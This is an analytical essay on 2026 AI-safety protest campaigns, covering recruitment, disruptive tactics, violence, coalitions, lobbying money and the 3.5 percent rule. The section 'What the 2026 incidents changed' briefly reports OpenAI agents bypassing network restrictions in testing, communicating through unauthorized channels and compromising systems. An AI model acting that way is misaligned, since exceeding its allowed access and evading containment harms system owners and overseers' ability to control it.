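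Centola calls this complex contagion, which he argues applies to behavior that is demanding, risky or controversial. Registering for a website is none of these, and the buddies were strangers, so an organizer can't learn from the experiment how many friends it takes to get somebody to a march. Da Rui and Fournes rely on his work to argue that broadcasts can spread small acts, but that people take a public stand only after repeated contact with others they trust.

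If they are right, ten recruits in one church or office will initially help PauseAI more than ten recruits in ten cities, because friends of the first group will hear about the cause several times. But someone eventually has to start a cluster where PauseAI has no members, and Centola's results suggest that a lone volunteer will find this hard.

### Waiting for something to happen

People who know that others share their concern may still wait to act, because the catastrophe is in the future and hard to imagine. The forum post *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues that stories about extinction leave people feeling powerless because they offer no survivor to root for and no role to play. The post cites surveys by the Seismic Foundation of more than 10,000 people in five countries, in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years. A drop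 that large is somewhat suspect, because even a small change in the question can change the results a lot.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) supports the post's advice. It tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people. Warnings about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. But the study measured only reactions to the messages, so it doesn't show whether they would lead people to act.

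Reports of real harm can also change opinions. In an experiment in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), some respondents read about political campaigns that had used AI to deceive voters. Of these, 38 percent supported a complete stop to developing and using AI, compared with 29 percent of those who hadn't read about this deception.

A real accident brought opponents of nuclear power marchers as well as public sympathy. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and less than six weeks later at least 65,000 people marched against nuclear power in Washington. The accident had frightened many thousands of families near the plant into leaving home. Anti-nuclear groups had also been organizing for years, so they were able to call the march. The writers Mark and Paul Engler call such a surge a "moment of the whirlwind". Drawing on their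 work, Da Rui and Fournes think it helps only a movement that exists before the event.

### What the 2026 incidents changed

The AI campaigns also had trigger events in 2026. Yeni Şafak reported that in July, OpenAI's agents bypassed network restrictions during internal testing, communicated through unauthorized channels and compromised parts of Hugging Face's and OpenAI's systems. OpenAI later described the incident as a warning. By mid-September, it had also disclosed six cases of "unexpected or concerning" behavior by its models, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears*. Coxon resigned from Anthropic the same month.

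These events brought attention, but their effect on opinion is hard to see. Annenberg's interviews ended on July 19, and the October poll in Georgia found about the same support for more regulation. The two polls asked different people different questions, so comparing them could easily miss a modest change in either direction.

PauseAI's sign-ups doubled after the break-in and reached nearly 14 times the old rate in the week of Coxon's warning. The earlier incidents had probably made people more willing to believe him. He had also given up his job, which showed other worried people that someone who knew the technology shared their fears.

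No campaign seems to have published its donations for the weeks before and after these events. Those figures would be a better test than applications, because a donor has to give something up.

The best comparison of turnout comes from San Francisco, where Stop the AI Race marched three times in 2026. Trazzi counted nearly 200 people in March. Hunter (2026, *Photos*) reported hundreds on July 11, before the public knew about the break-in. Financial Express put that crowd at about 400, while Hindustan Times cited the San Francisco Chronicle's figure of over 200 (*Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*). Torrez (2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*) reported about two dozen in September, after the break-in and Coxon's warning.

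| March in San Francisco, 2026 | Day of the week | Estimated attendance | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 21 | Saturday | nearly 200 | Trazzi |
| July 11 | Saturday | over 200, or about 400 | Hindustan Times; Financial Express |
| September 17 | Thursday | about two dozen, or "dozens" | Torrez; Africanews |

The crowd shrank by around 90 percent between July and September, while PauseAI's sign-ups rose sharply. That doesn't show that the incidents put anyone off, because the September march began on a Thursday morning, when most people with jobs can't easily come, and the two groups recruit separately. Hundreds of people marched in London in November, but it is unclear whether that was many more than in February. Irreplaceable's October walkout, which KQED described as a nationwide protest, doesn't help answer this either, because there was no earlier walkout to compare it with.

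The incidents therefore raised attention and sign-ups, but nobody has shown that they raised turnout by much. One reason may be that an alarmed person can fill in a form the same evening but can march only if somebody has organized a march. PauseAI said before the break-in that newcomers were arriving faster than it could take them in, and the September surge in applications would have made this worse.

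### Does disruption help?

Campaigners who don't want to wait for an accident can get attention through disruptive protests. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), the psychologists Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff tested how such protests affect public support. Participants in six experiments read or watched accounts of protests by various movements, including campaigns for animal rights and against abortion. They supported a movement less when its protesters blocked a highway or vandalized property than when its protesters used more moderate tactics. Participants saw the disruptive tactics as immoral and found it harder to identify with the protesters. In five of the six experiments, they also became less supportive of the cause itself.

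A disruptive group may still help its more moderate allies. Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) ran two experiments with 2,772 people, who read about a moderate group and a second group in the same movement. When the second group used radical tactics, people thought the moderate group was less radical, identified with it more and supported it more. A second group with radical aims but ordinary tactics did not have this effect. These findings are compatible with the earlier results, which concerned support for the disruptive movement rather than for a more moderate group beside it.

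Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory. In November 2022, supporters of the British climate group Just Stop Oil climbed gantries above the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic on several days. The researchers surveyed 1,415 people before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from about 50 to 53 percent, and it rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. Support for climate policies did not change detectably. The study had no comparison group of people who were not exposed to the protests, and a United Nations climate summit was in the news the same week, so the small rise could have another cause.

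Stop AI is the AI group most similar to Just Stop Oil. Its members blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco several times in 2024 and 2025, and police arrested some of them. Blocking an office door inconveniences far fewer strangers than blocking a motorway, so it should anger fewer people, but fewer people also hear about it. Stop AI can't make PauseAI look moderate to people who have never heard of either group, whereas nearly everyone in Britain had heard of Just Stop Oil by the end of its motorway protests.

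Simpson and colleagues told their participants plainly that there were two groups, but a newspaper reader may well take PauseAI, PauseAI US, Stop AI and Stop the AI Race for one organization because their names are so similar. A blockade by one could then reduce support for all of them.

PauseAI's leaders seem to want the benefits of disruption without being associated with it. Da Rui and Fournes say that a movement needs radicals who widen the range of ideas politicians will consider, alongside experts, organizers and lobbyists, but they don't want PauseAI to be the radical group. They use protests to show how many people care, and they worry that voters will mistake PauseAI for a group that simply hates technology.

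There is less reason to expect a backlash against hunger strikes, because the strikers harm mainly themselves, while the protests that Feinberg and colleagues studied harmed or obstructed other people. The 2025 strikes got press coverage with only a handful of participants. They also made Trazzi known, according to Financial Express, and six months later he led nearly 200 people through San Francisco. His campaign points out on its website that Hassabis answered "I think so" when a Bloomberg journalist asked about a collective pause in January 2026, but there is no evidence that the strike outside his company's offices prompted the answer. No one has surveyed the public about the strikes, so their effect on opinion is unknown.

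### Violence

Violence could harm the campaigns much more than a blockade would. In November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside after it learned of an alleged threat from a man who had belonged to Stop AI. The group said he had assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence, and that it had expelled him and warned the police. In April 2026, somebody threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Nobody was hurt, and PauseAI condemned the attack.

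Da Rui and Fournes consider association with violence the one failure that could destroy their movement if they responded slowly. PauseAI's rule is to publicly disown any person or group that advocates violence and to refuse any alliance with them. Da Rui and Fournes also list incidents staged by opponents as a risk, so a group may have to respond before it knows who was responsible.

This rule is sensible, but it can't prevent an attack by someone who never asks for permission. A campaign that tells the public everyone may die will reach a few unstable people. PauseAI's training and local meetings may help, because members who know each other have a chance to notice, as Stop AI's members did, when someone stops believing in peaceful methods.

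### Two dozen people at a conference of 43,000

The September march in San Francisco also shows how a small crowd can hurt a campaign. The organizers chose the last day of Dreamforce, a technology conference that brought about 43,000 people to the city, according to Africanews. Altman, Amodei and Nvidia's Jensen Huang spoke there. The marchers walked from OpenAI's headquarters past Anthropic's offices to City Hall, where they asked the mayor to declare a local AI state of emergency. They chalked "Extinction is on the table" on the pavement and urged OpenAI and Anthropic employees to quit.

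The two dozen marchers got a lot of publicity for such a small group, including coverage on a local television station's website and by an international news outlet. But the station opened its summary with the size of the crowd, and Eastman (2026) used the small turnout against them. In *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, written for the conservative site Legal Insurrection, she called the marchers "a small but vocal contingent" and put the word "protests" in quotation marks.

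Eastman would probably have criticized a large march too, but the small turnout made her charge of a manufactured panic easier to believe. July's crowd had been at least eight times as large, and people came out onto balconies and restaurant patios to film it, according to Hindustan Times. One of July's marchers, the AI researcher Aleesa Carbo, thought demonstrations might not change much by themselves but could encourage people to contact their representatives.

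A small march could reinforce the belief of people who are already worried that few others share their concern. Somebody who saw two dozen people outside a conference of 43,000 would have had no reason to suspect that most Americans want more regulation of AI. An organizer who expects a crowd that small might do better to hold a talk or a training day, where two dozen people can fill the room.

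## Uneven stakes and the building of coalitions

A law that protects everybody a little and costs a few companies a lot tends to have organized opponents and disorganized supporters. The political scientist James Q. Wilson explained why in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), where he sorted policies by who expects to gain and who expects to lose.

### Wilson's grid

| | A few people gain a lot | Many people gain a little |
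|---|---|---|
| **A few people pay a lot** | Interest-group politics, such as making AI companies pay authors for using their books | Entrepreneurial politics, such as binding oversight of frontier AI |
| **Many people pay a little** | Client politics, such as a tax break for a data center | Majoritarian politics, such as lessons about AI in every school |

People with a large stake in a proposal notice it early and can easily find each other, as Olson had said of small groups, while people with a small or uncertain stake mostly do neither. In the top right cell, the companies that would pay start lobbying at once, while the public that would benefit is busy with other things. Wilson thought such laws passed mainly when somebody took up the cause on the public's behalf, often after a scandal. Ralph Nader did this for car safety with a 1965 book accusing carmakers of neglecting it. General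 Motors hired detectives to investigate him, its president had to apologize at a Senate hearing in 1966, and Congress passed a car safety law that year.

Frontier AI rules belong in the same cell, since a handful of companies would bear the burden of inspections or a halt and everyone would share the protection. But the rules could move to another cell, because a policy's place in Wilson's grid depends on who people expect to bear the burden. If the companies persuade voters that a pause would delay a cure for cancer, many patients and their families will expect to be harmed too. The companies also disagree with each other, and Anthropic has put a lot of money behind candidates who want stricter rules.

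### What the companies do with their advantage

British ministers have to publish lists of their meetings with outside organizations. lgonza and a co-author went through the lists for October 2024 to December 2025 and found at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry or its supporters. Of these, 314 were at the technology department, or about five a week. The department heard 8.7 industry voices for every voice from outside the industry. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, and everyone outside the industry had 28 between them. (Multiplying 28 by 8.7 gives only about 244, so the ratio presumably leaves out some of the 314 meetings.)

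ControlAI had about one ministerial meeting in the same period and none at the technology department. The comparison is misleading about both sides. ControlAI had chosen to brief ordinary members of Parliament, whose meetings nobody has to disclose. Ministers meet companies as part of their job, and they can still refuse what Google asks for.

In the United States, the industry's owners and investors also spend on elections through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but can't give money directly to candidates. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation of AI, and Public First wants stricter oversight. The table combines figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

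| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Spent on the 2026 midterms | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed who won | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary in New York | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

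The win counts are poor evidence of what the money achieved, because Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats, most of whom would have won anyway. Its clearest success was the June defeat of Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, even though Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him. Its clearest failure was in South Carolina, where the network and an allied committee spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the report, supporting a Republican senator who lost a normally safe seat.

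The group also could not rely on the people it helped. It spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and came out in favor of state AI rules that its funders oppose. As the election approached, both networks largely stopped spending on close races. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept that only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. The Intercept thought the industry had pulled back after learning how voters felt about data centers and AI.

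Opponents of regulation also need fewer wins than its supporters. A federal law has to get through the House, the Senate and the White House, and most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators. Leading the Future can stop such a bill with 41 senators on its side, and it also benefits from lawmakers who agree only to weaken the bill.

About half of the $80 million that Public First's main committee had raised came from Anthropic, so its budget doesn't show that the public had overcome free-riding. Both networks are enthusiastic about AI, as NDTV Profit notes, and neither seeks a pause. People who march for a pause have no committee of that size on their side.

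### How unequal stakes can help a campaign

Some supporters of a law care about it far more than others, and Oliver and Marwell argued that this makes it easier to start organizing. Suppose one person must spend 150 hours to start a local group. In one town, 1,000 supporters would each give two hours. In another, 990 supporters would give nothing and ten would give 200 hours each. The total is 2,000 hours in both towns, but only the second will get a group, because nobody in the first would give 150 hours. A campaign that surveys its supporters should therefore look at the most committed few as well as the average.

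In a 1993 model by the sociologist Douglas Heckathorn, unequal stakes help a group when everyone contributes voluntarily. But when members can also pressure each other to contribute, a group with very unequal stakes may split, because the people with the least to gain resist the pressure.

The few people who start a campaign tend to decide what it asks for. PauseAI's founders were worried about extinction, so it asks for a pause. A campaign founded by people whose electricity bills had doubled would probably ask for something else.

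### People with something to lose already

People who live near a planned data center worry about its noise, its water use and their electricity bills, and they can object to it without having any opinion on superintelligence. They have also had the most success at the ballot box. Forty-three American cities voted in November 2026 to restrict data centers. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Democrats in Texas and Ohio, two states with many data centers under construction, used voters' unease to defeat a Republican governor and a Republican senator. In Britain, the environmental charity Global Action Plan coordinated several demonstrations against data centers on the weekend of the London march.

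Unions can bargain with employers directly, and they already have members, dues and meeting rooms. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from counting AI output as a writer's work or making writers use AI. The contract benefited the writers it covered, so they had a personal reason to take part. The Massachusetts Teachers Association joined the October walkout with its own demands, which its president summed up as "educators, not ed-tech" (Boston 25 News, 2026).

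Artists object that companies train AI on their work without permission and then sell a replacement for it. They have marched and sued. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies of their books.

Some parents have also sued AI companies. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son's suicide, and the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in 2025 after his suicide. Raine's father and Garcia testified in the Senate that September. They wanted companies to be held responsible for harm to children, which is close to Humans in Control's demand for liability. Senators would find these parents much harder to ignore than a statistic, and few in either party would want to argue with them.

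Students worry about the jobs they are training for. The organizer at the Colorado School of Mines told Denver7 that computer engineers had studied for four years to enter a market that "kind of doesn't want them." She also complained that classmates use AI for tests and homework. Because students see each other every day, a campus is one of the easier places to organize a walkout.

### Employees of AI companies

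AI researchers and engineers have more leverage than any marcher because their employers would struggle to replace them. Reis (2025) recalls in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* that Google employees pressed the company in 2018 to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon AI program, but thought such resistance had weakened since then.

It seems to have revived in 2026. After Bores lost his primary in June, many OpenAI employees objected to the role Leading the Future had played, and Brockman backed out of giving the group another $25 million, about 40 times what PauseAI has spent since 2023. Brockman may have had other reasons, but no march has had a comparable effect on the industry's election spending.

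Staff of competing AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement in July. Because they asked the government only for the ability to slow AI down and left open when to use it, people who disagreed about a pause could sign together. A slowdown could reduce the value of the shares that many AI employees own in their companies, so their support is more convincing than that of people with nothing to lose. By September some employees were much blunter. *Irreplaceable* quotes Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, who thought that AI might kill everyone "and we need to slow down."

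Campaigners disagree about whether to treat these employees as allies. Humans in Control accepts their donations. PauseAI US tells them that making AI more capable is morally wrong, and its development director defended this in a comment on da Rui and Fournes's post, arguing that people who join AI companies otherwise hear only praise. Another commenter said Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, had repeatedly attacked him and others in AI safety, and that this made it hard to work with her group. Heckathorn's model would predict a quarrel like this, since PauseAI US is pressing people to give up a salary that its own members never had.

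### Why partners may settle separately

Most groups with a direct stake could get what they want while frontier development continued. A company can build its data center in another county, pay authors, add parental controls or sign a contract that protects a union's members. Each deal would give one partner less reason to march for the others, and several deals together would probably cost the company less than a pause. The employees' statement is an exception because it concerns the speed of frontier development itself.

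Data centers are a partial exception too. Companies need enormous ones to train frontier models, so if enough towns refuse them, training could slow even though no town intended that. But towns compete for tax revenue, and a company needs only a few of them to agree.

### The London march of February 2026

PauseAI's British branch and Pull the Plug brought several of these groups together on February 28, when about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. Transformer's reporter met picture-book illustrators, one of whom had spent six hours making a flag that called AI "the thief of everything," as well as a musician and people worried about data centers' water use.

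The speakers were just as mixed. PauseAI's leaders talked about extinction. Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Outside Meta's office, the host asked the crowd whether they trusted technology companies with their jobs, their data and their children. Fournes told the marchers that their concerns differed but they had all reached the same conclusion, "slow down."

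The conclusion was vague enough that the two groups could march together without agreeing on a policy. Its vagueness also seems to have attracted new people. Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon had dominated that week's AI headlines, but the marchers the reporter asked hadn't been following it.

Afterwards, people discussed their fears in small groups. Da Rui and Fournes say that those who had come because of present-day harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord." If so, this is a strong argument for broad coalitions, because people who came for their own reasons left wanting what PauseAI wants. But this is the organizers' own account, and they don't say how many people changed their minds. People who stay for a discussion PauseAI helped arrange are also more likely than most to agree with the group.

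By November the two groups were recruiting for separate London marches two weeks apart. Margaret Levi and Gillian Murphy, who studied the 1999 protests against the World Trade Organization in Seattle, distinguished coalitions that form for one event from those that last. Partners in a single event need to agree on little more than its date and what they are protesting. To form a lasting coalition, they also have to commit money and staff and agree on how to make decisions. The London groups had less reason to do that while each was still trying to build its own membership.

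### The Freeze AI walkout

Irreplaceable's walkout on October 20 had many more partners. Irreplaceable listed 18 organizations the week before and 22 in a later list. They included the Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement, the consumer group Public Citizen and the union National Nurses United. Only three of them (Humans in Control, Stop the AI Race and Evitable) work mainly on the dangers of AI. PauseAI, PauseAI US, ControlAI and MIRI weren't on the list.

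The organizers' promise not to give up "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives" for AI companies' profits gave almost every partner something to care about. Local groups then chose what to emphasize. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) named seven universities whose students were expected at the State House. News 12 Westchester's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported on a college north of New York City.

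| Place | What participants emphasized | Reported turnout |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, outside OpenAI | Unelected technology companies; water for people instead of data centers | about two dozen |
| Denver, Golden and Fort Collins | A statewide moratorium; data centers; jobs for graduates | no count |
| Florida A&M University | Surveillance; employers who let AI reject applicants | no count |
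| Boston | Public oversight; teachers instead of technology in schools | no count |
| State University of New York at Purchase | A freeze | dozens |

KQED reported rallies in 50 cities and campuses, but nobody seems to have published a national total. If San Francisco's two dozen participants were typical, about 1,200 people took part; if the average was three times as high, about 3,600 did. Boston and New York may well have drawn bigger crowds than San Francisco, so a few thousand is a reasonable guess, though it is based on very few counts. That would be more people than any single AI march had drawn, but they were spread across small local groups.

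A single school had a larger walkout in November without a national partner. WSHU's *New Haven students walk out over AI* (2026) describes how an arts high school in Connecticut used AI to make a poster celebrating a student, Gabriel, who was upset to be in it. He contacted another student, Ash Emka, and they planned a petition and then a walkout. On the day of the walkout, the school held an assembly and told students to discuss the pros and cons of AI with the person next to them. Emka felt the school was treating students like children. Nearly 200 students walked out, and the principal marked them absent.

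That is about eight times the crowd outside OpenAI in October. The New Haven students were objecting to a specific insult to a classmate, and they could complain to someone in the same building. But the school could satisfy many of them by asking its art students to make the posters, as Emka suggested, and no AI company would have to change anything.

### Whether a broad coalition is worth it

The main argument for a broad coalition is that it attracts more people. Financial Express reported that July's marchers in San Francisco were worried about rising rents, job cuts and the environment as well as extinction. Scott Alexander had expected about half of them to come from groups opposed to data centers, and thought such a march had to work this way. Da Rui and Fournes expect their movement to grow faster once people see AI safety as protecting themselves, because movements whose members defend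 their own interests have generally done better than those acting for others.

Nella Van Dyke's (2003) study of more than 2,600 protests at nine American colleges between 1930 and 1990 offers some support. Local threats tended to unite groups within one movement, while larger threats that affected many kinds of people brought different movements together. AI plausibly threatens nurses, illustrators and computer science students at once, so her findings would lead one to expect a coalition like Irreplaceable's.

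PauseAI's own attempt to broaden its support is a campaign called "AI is not just coming for your job," which starts with employment and moves on to catastrophe. In France, the campaign gained six partner organizations, held demonstrations in three cities on the same day and collected more than 70 personal testimonies. Le Monde publicized the campaign's survey. PauseAI has not published how many of the people who came because they were worried about their jobs later supported a pause, which is the result that matters most for the organization.

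A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of its recruits care much less about extinction than about other harms. When somebody raises data centers, he and his colleagues try to stick to the facts and bring the conversation back to extinction. A commenter wrote that this was quite different from what they had seen of PauseAI in Britain, and asked whether the Australians could advise the British group.

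Some partners' aims also conflict with those of the existing campaigns. ControlAI's statement, which 125 British parliamentarians had signed by May 2026, praises specialized AI for helping science, medicine and public services. Many of the illustrators in London and the students in New Haven want much less AI of any kind. If ControlAI joined a march against AI in general, a politician who had signed because the statement was moderate might regret signing. Financial Express called July's marchers "AI-hating." Da Rui and Fournes fear that label, but they also say PauseAI needs a "broad church" to grow quickly enough.

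PauseAI is strict about its message but relaxed about who joins. Local groups can run their own campaigns but can't contradict the organization's founding documents, and the central organization can revoke their right to use its name. Important press requests go to its communications director. These rules can keep a PauseAI chapter from departing from the message, but they don't bind a partner such as Pull the Plug.

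Another objection is that others could take over a large movement. One commenter passed on an argument from a private group chat that AI companies might turn public anger into rules that shield them from competition. The example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to regulate the railroads and which critics say came to serve them. Others replied that companies can capture a regulator whether or not a mass movement asked for it, so this is a reason to write the law carefully. A similar worry came up within PauseAI when a volunteer suggested guidelines for ethical investment in AI. A colleague who had worked on climate warned that companies could use such schemes to look responsible without changing much.

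Politicians seem to notice whether protesters agree. Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave (2017) showed Belgian politicians fictional television reports of a demonstration, varying the size of the crowd and how united, committed and respectable it looked. Size and unity had the most influence on the politicians' views. A broad coalition gains size but may lose unity, unless its members agree on one request.

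Britain's Big Ask campaign combined a broad coalition with a single demand. Friends of the Earth started it in 2005 and, as lgonza and a co-author recount, more than 100 organizations joined a coalition behind it. They cared about the climate for many different reasons, but they all asked for a law that would bind the government to cut emissions. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 412 MPs signed a motion in support. The Freeze AI partners shared the word "freeze", but they wanted a Colorado moratorium, limits on surveillance and fewer screens in schools, which would need different laws from different authorities. The Big Ask is the better model for a campaign that wants binding oversight.

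### The risk of belonging to one party

AI campaigns in the United States could also become a Democratic cause. Most of Irreplaceable's better-known partners are on the left, and dozens of Democrats won in November after campaigning against technology companies. Miller and colleagues quote Democrats who treat the results as a mandate to take on the industry. The party did well overall that year, so AI may have mattered less than these Democrats think, but politicians who believe an issue won them votes will campaign on it again.

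For now, many Republicans also want more regulation, and Public First has tried to keep it that way. Two former congressmen, a Democrat and a Republican, lead the group, and it backed candidates from both parties. PauseAI also says it chooses language and partners acceptable across the political mainstream, and people from four political families spoke at its conference at the European Parliament. Climate policy shows how quickly this kind of agreement can disappear. Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap (2011) found that the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' beliefs about global warming widened steadily between 2001 and 2010.

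A campaign tied to one party suffers when that party loses. The Conservative Environment Network had more than 130 British MPs at its peak and 49 after the 2024 election, when most Conservative MPs lost their seats. A campaign can also suffer when its party wins. Michael Heaney and Fabio Rojas surveyed more than 5,000 people at American protests against the Iraq and Afghanistan wars between 2007 and 2009. Many were Democrats who had come partly because they opposed President Bush, and they stopped coming once their party won, although both wars continued. If a Democrat wins in 2028, Irreplaceable could lose much of its crowd in the first hundred days of 2029, when it plans to push its law through Congress.

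## How much participation political effect requires

Irreplaceable hopes to get a law through a new Congress in 2029, but nobody knows how many participants that would take. Activists often use 3.5 percent of the population as a benchmark. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025), the figure has spread through newsletters, podcasts and activist websites, and one organizer called it "kind of a golden rule."

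The 3.5 percent figure comes from movements that tried to overthrow governments, and it is a poor guide to what it takes to pass a law. In Britain, 3.5 percent of the population is about 2.4 million people, and in the United States it is about 12 million. London's largest AI march drew perhaps 1,000, so a British campaign would have to grow about 2,400-fold to reach that level.

### Where the 3.5 percent figure comes from

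For *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that sought to remove a government, expel an occupying army or win independence for a territory. They recorded whether each campaign was mainly violent, how many people took part, and whether it achieved its goal within about a year of its peak. About 53 percent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones.

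The 3.5 percent figure is the number of people at a campaign's largest single event divided by the country's population. People who signed a petition, sympathized from home or came only on other days don't count. In a 2013 talk, Chenoweth pointed out that no campaign in the data had failed after passing that level. Robson (2019) made the claim just as strongly to BBC readers in *The '3.5% rule'*, writing that such movements had "never failed to bring about change."

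Very few campaigns have ever involved more than 3.5 percent of the population, and a perfect record over so few cases proves little. If ten campaigns had passed that threshold and each had a one in four chance of failing, all ten would still succeed about 6 percent of the time.

In *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, Chenoweth (2024) reports an exception to the rule in Bahrain, where the uprising of 2011 to 2014 failed although more than 6 percent of the population took part at its peak. Saudi troops had entered the country to support the monarchy. Most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5 percent. Chenoweth therefore calls the rule a tendency rather than a law, and thinks that organization, momentum and strategy probably matter about as much as size.

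Size may also be partly a result of success. As Granovetter's model suggests, many people join only when a movement looks large, and some wait until it looks likely to win. A campaign that got 3.5 percent of the population into the streets without wide support behind them would not have the same chance of success. Commons Library, a website for campaigners, quotes Chenoweth's observation that large-scale participation is usually "the tip of the iceberg." Small campaigns that failed early are also harder for researchers to find, a problem Chenoweth and Stephan discussed.

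Even if the rule were exact, a campaign for AI regulation could learn very little from it. In Robson's example of the Philippines in 1986, millions of people filled the streets of Manila and President Marcos fell on the fourth day, largely because parts of the army changed sides. A dictator cannot stay in office if his soldiers will not obey him, but a British prime minister who ignored a march about AI would still have a working police force and a majority in Parliament. However, the marchers can succeed without removing her from office if a few hundred lawmakers vote for their bill, and that might take far fewer than 2.4 million people.

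Extinction Rebellion used the 3.5 percent figure to plan its climate protests in Britain. The researcher Kyle Matthews criticized this in 2020, mainly because the evidence came from struggles against mostly undemocratic governments.

### Using rain to measure what a protest does

The effect of protests in democracies is hard to measure. Large protests usually happen where many people already agree with the protesters, so politicians there might have moved in the same direction anyway. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) used the weather to separate the effect of protests from that of existing support.

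The Tea Party was a conservative movement against taxes and government spending. On April 15, 2009, the deadline for American tax returns, between 440,000 and 810,000 people, or about 0.14 to 0.26 percent of the population, attended its rallies in more than 500 places. Most of the activists were getting involved for the first time.

It rained in some counties that day and stayed dry in others. Madestam and colleagues compared counties with similar populations, past voting and usual chances of April rain, so whether a particular county got wet was a matter of luck. Rain kept some people at home. If dry counties later voted differently from wet ones, the rallies were probably the reason. The number of votes each extra protester brought in is then

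*extra votes in dry counties ÷ extra protesters in dry counties*

In a county of 100,000 people, the estimates imply that dry weather added about 83 protesters in 2009 and about 1,040 votes for Republican candidates to the House of Representatives in 2010, or between 12 and 13 votes per added protester. The margin of error is wide, from about 4 votes to about 21, but even the low end is well above one. Votes for Democrats hardly changed, which suggests that most of the extra Republican votes came from people who would otherwise not have voted.

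The rallies seem to have influenced sitting politicians too. The American Conservative Union scored members of the House on 24 votes in 2010, and members from dry districts took the conservative side about one more time than members from wet ones. Democrats in dry districts were also 9 percentage points more likely to retire.

As a check, Madestam and colleagues repeated the analysis with rainfall on other April days from 1980 to 2008, when there were no rallies. None of those days produced a combined effect as large. But the method assumes that rain affects votes only by reducing the crowd. A sunny rally may also get better press photographs and leave people in a better mood, in which case the estimate of 12 votes per protester includes some votes that were not due to the size of the crowd. A few of the results for congressional districts also weakened when the researchers measured rainfall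 differently.

Madestam and colleagues think the Tea Party rallies worked mainly by bringing together people who then kept organizing. Counties where it stayed dry on the day of the 2009 rallies later had more local organizers than rainy counties, and gave about 14 percent more to a Tea Party election committee in 2010. Their rallies in April 2010 were about twice as large as they would have been if it had rained the year before. This is good evidence for Han's advice to use each event to find people who will do more.

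The study shows that far less than 1 percent of a population can influence an election, but the Tea Party had advantages that the AI campaigns lack. Its supporters could vote for a Republican almost anywhere, while a voter who wants a pause usually has no candidate who supports one. Its rallies took place in hundreds of counties, with about 800 people at each on average, so many members of Congress had one among their own constituents. A march in London takes place in the constituencies of only two or three MPs. Irreplaceable's walkout in 50 places was closer to the Tea Party's approach, although its local crowds were much smaller.

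### Why a costly act tells a politician more

In Wouters and Walgrave's Belgian experiment, a demonstration's size and unity affected how important politicians thought the issue was, what position they took and what they said they would do about it. Their existing opinions also mattered a great deal, but politicians who disagreed with the protesters seem to have responded to size and unity about as much as those who agreed. The experiment recorded only what politicians said just after watching a short report, before any party leader or lobbyist had spoken to them.

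The political scientist Susanne Lohmann argued in 1993 that politicians pay attention to protests because they learn from them what the public wants. In her view, protests are informative because people have to give something up to take part.

Suppose 1,000 people in one constituency want AI regulation. Speaking up is worth $100 to 50 of them and $1 to the other 950. If an email takes 50 cents' worth of time, all 1,000 send one, and their MP can't tell how many care much. If attending a meeting at her office costs $50 in lost pay, only the 50 come. She then knows that at least 50 constituents care enough to lose half a day's wages, and that they will probably remember how she votes.

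Lohmann also expected politicians to discount people who would protest whatever happened. If the same 200 committed activists attend every march, an MP learns nothing about the wider public from seeing them again. She learns more from 100 accountants and parents who have never marched before. An act can therefore be uninformative because it demands so much that only the most committed people will do it. A 30-day hunger strike proves the striker is sincere, but an MP can't infer from it what her other constituents think.

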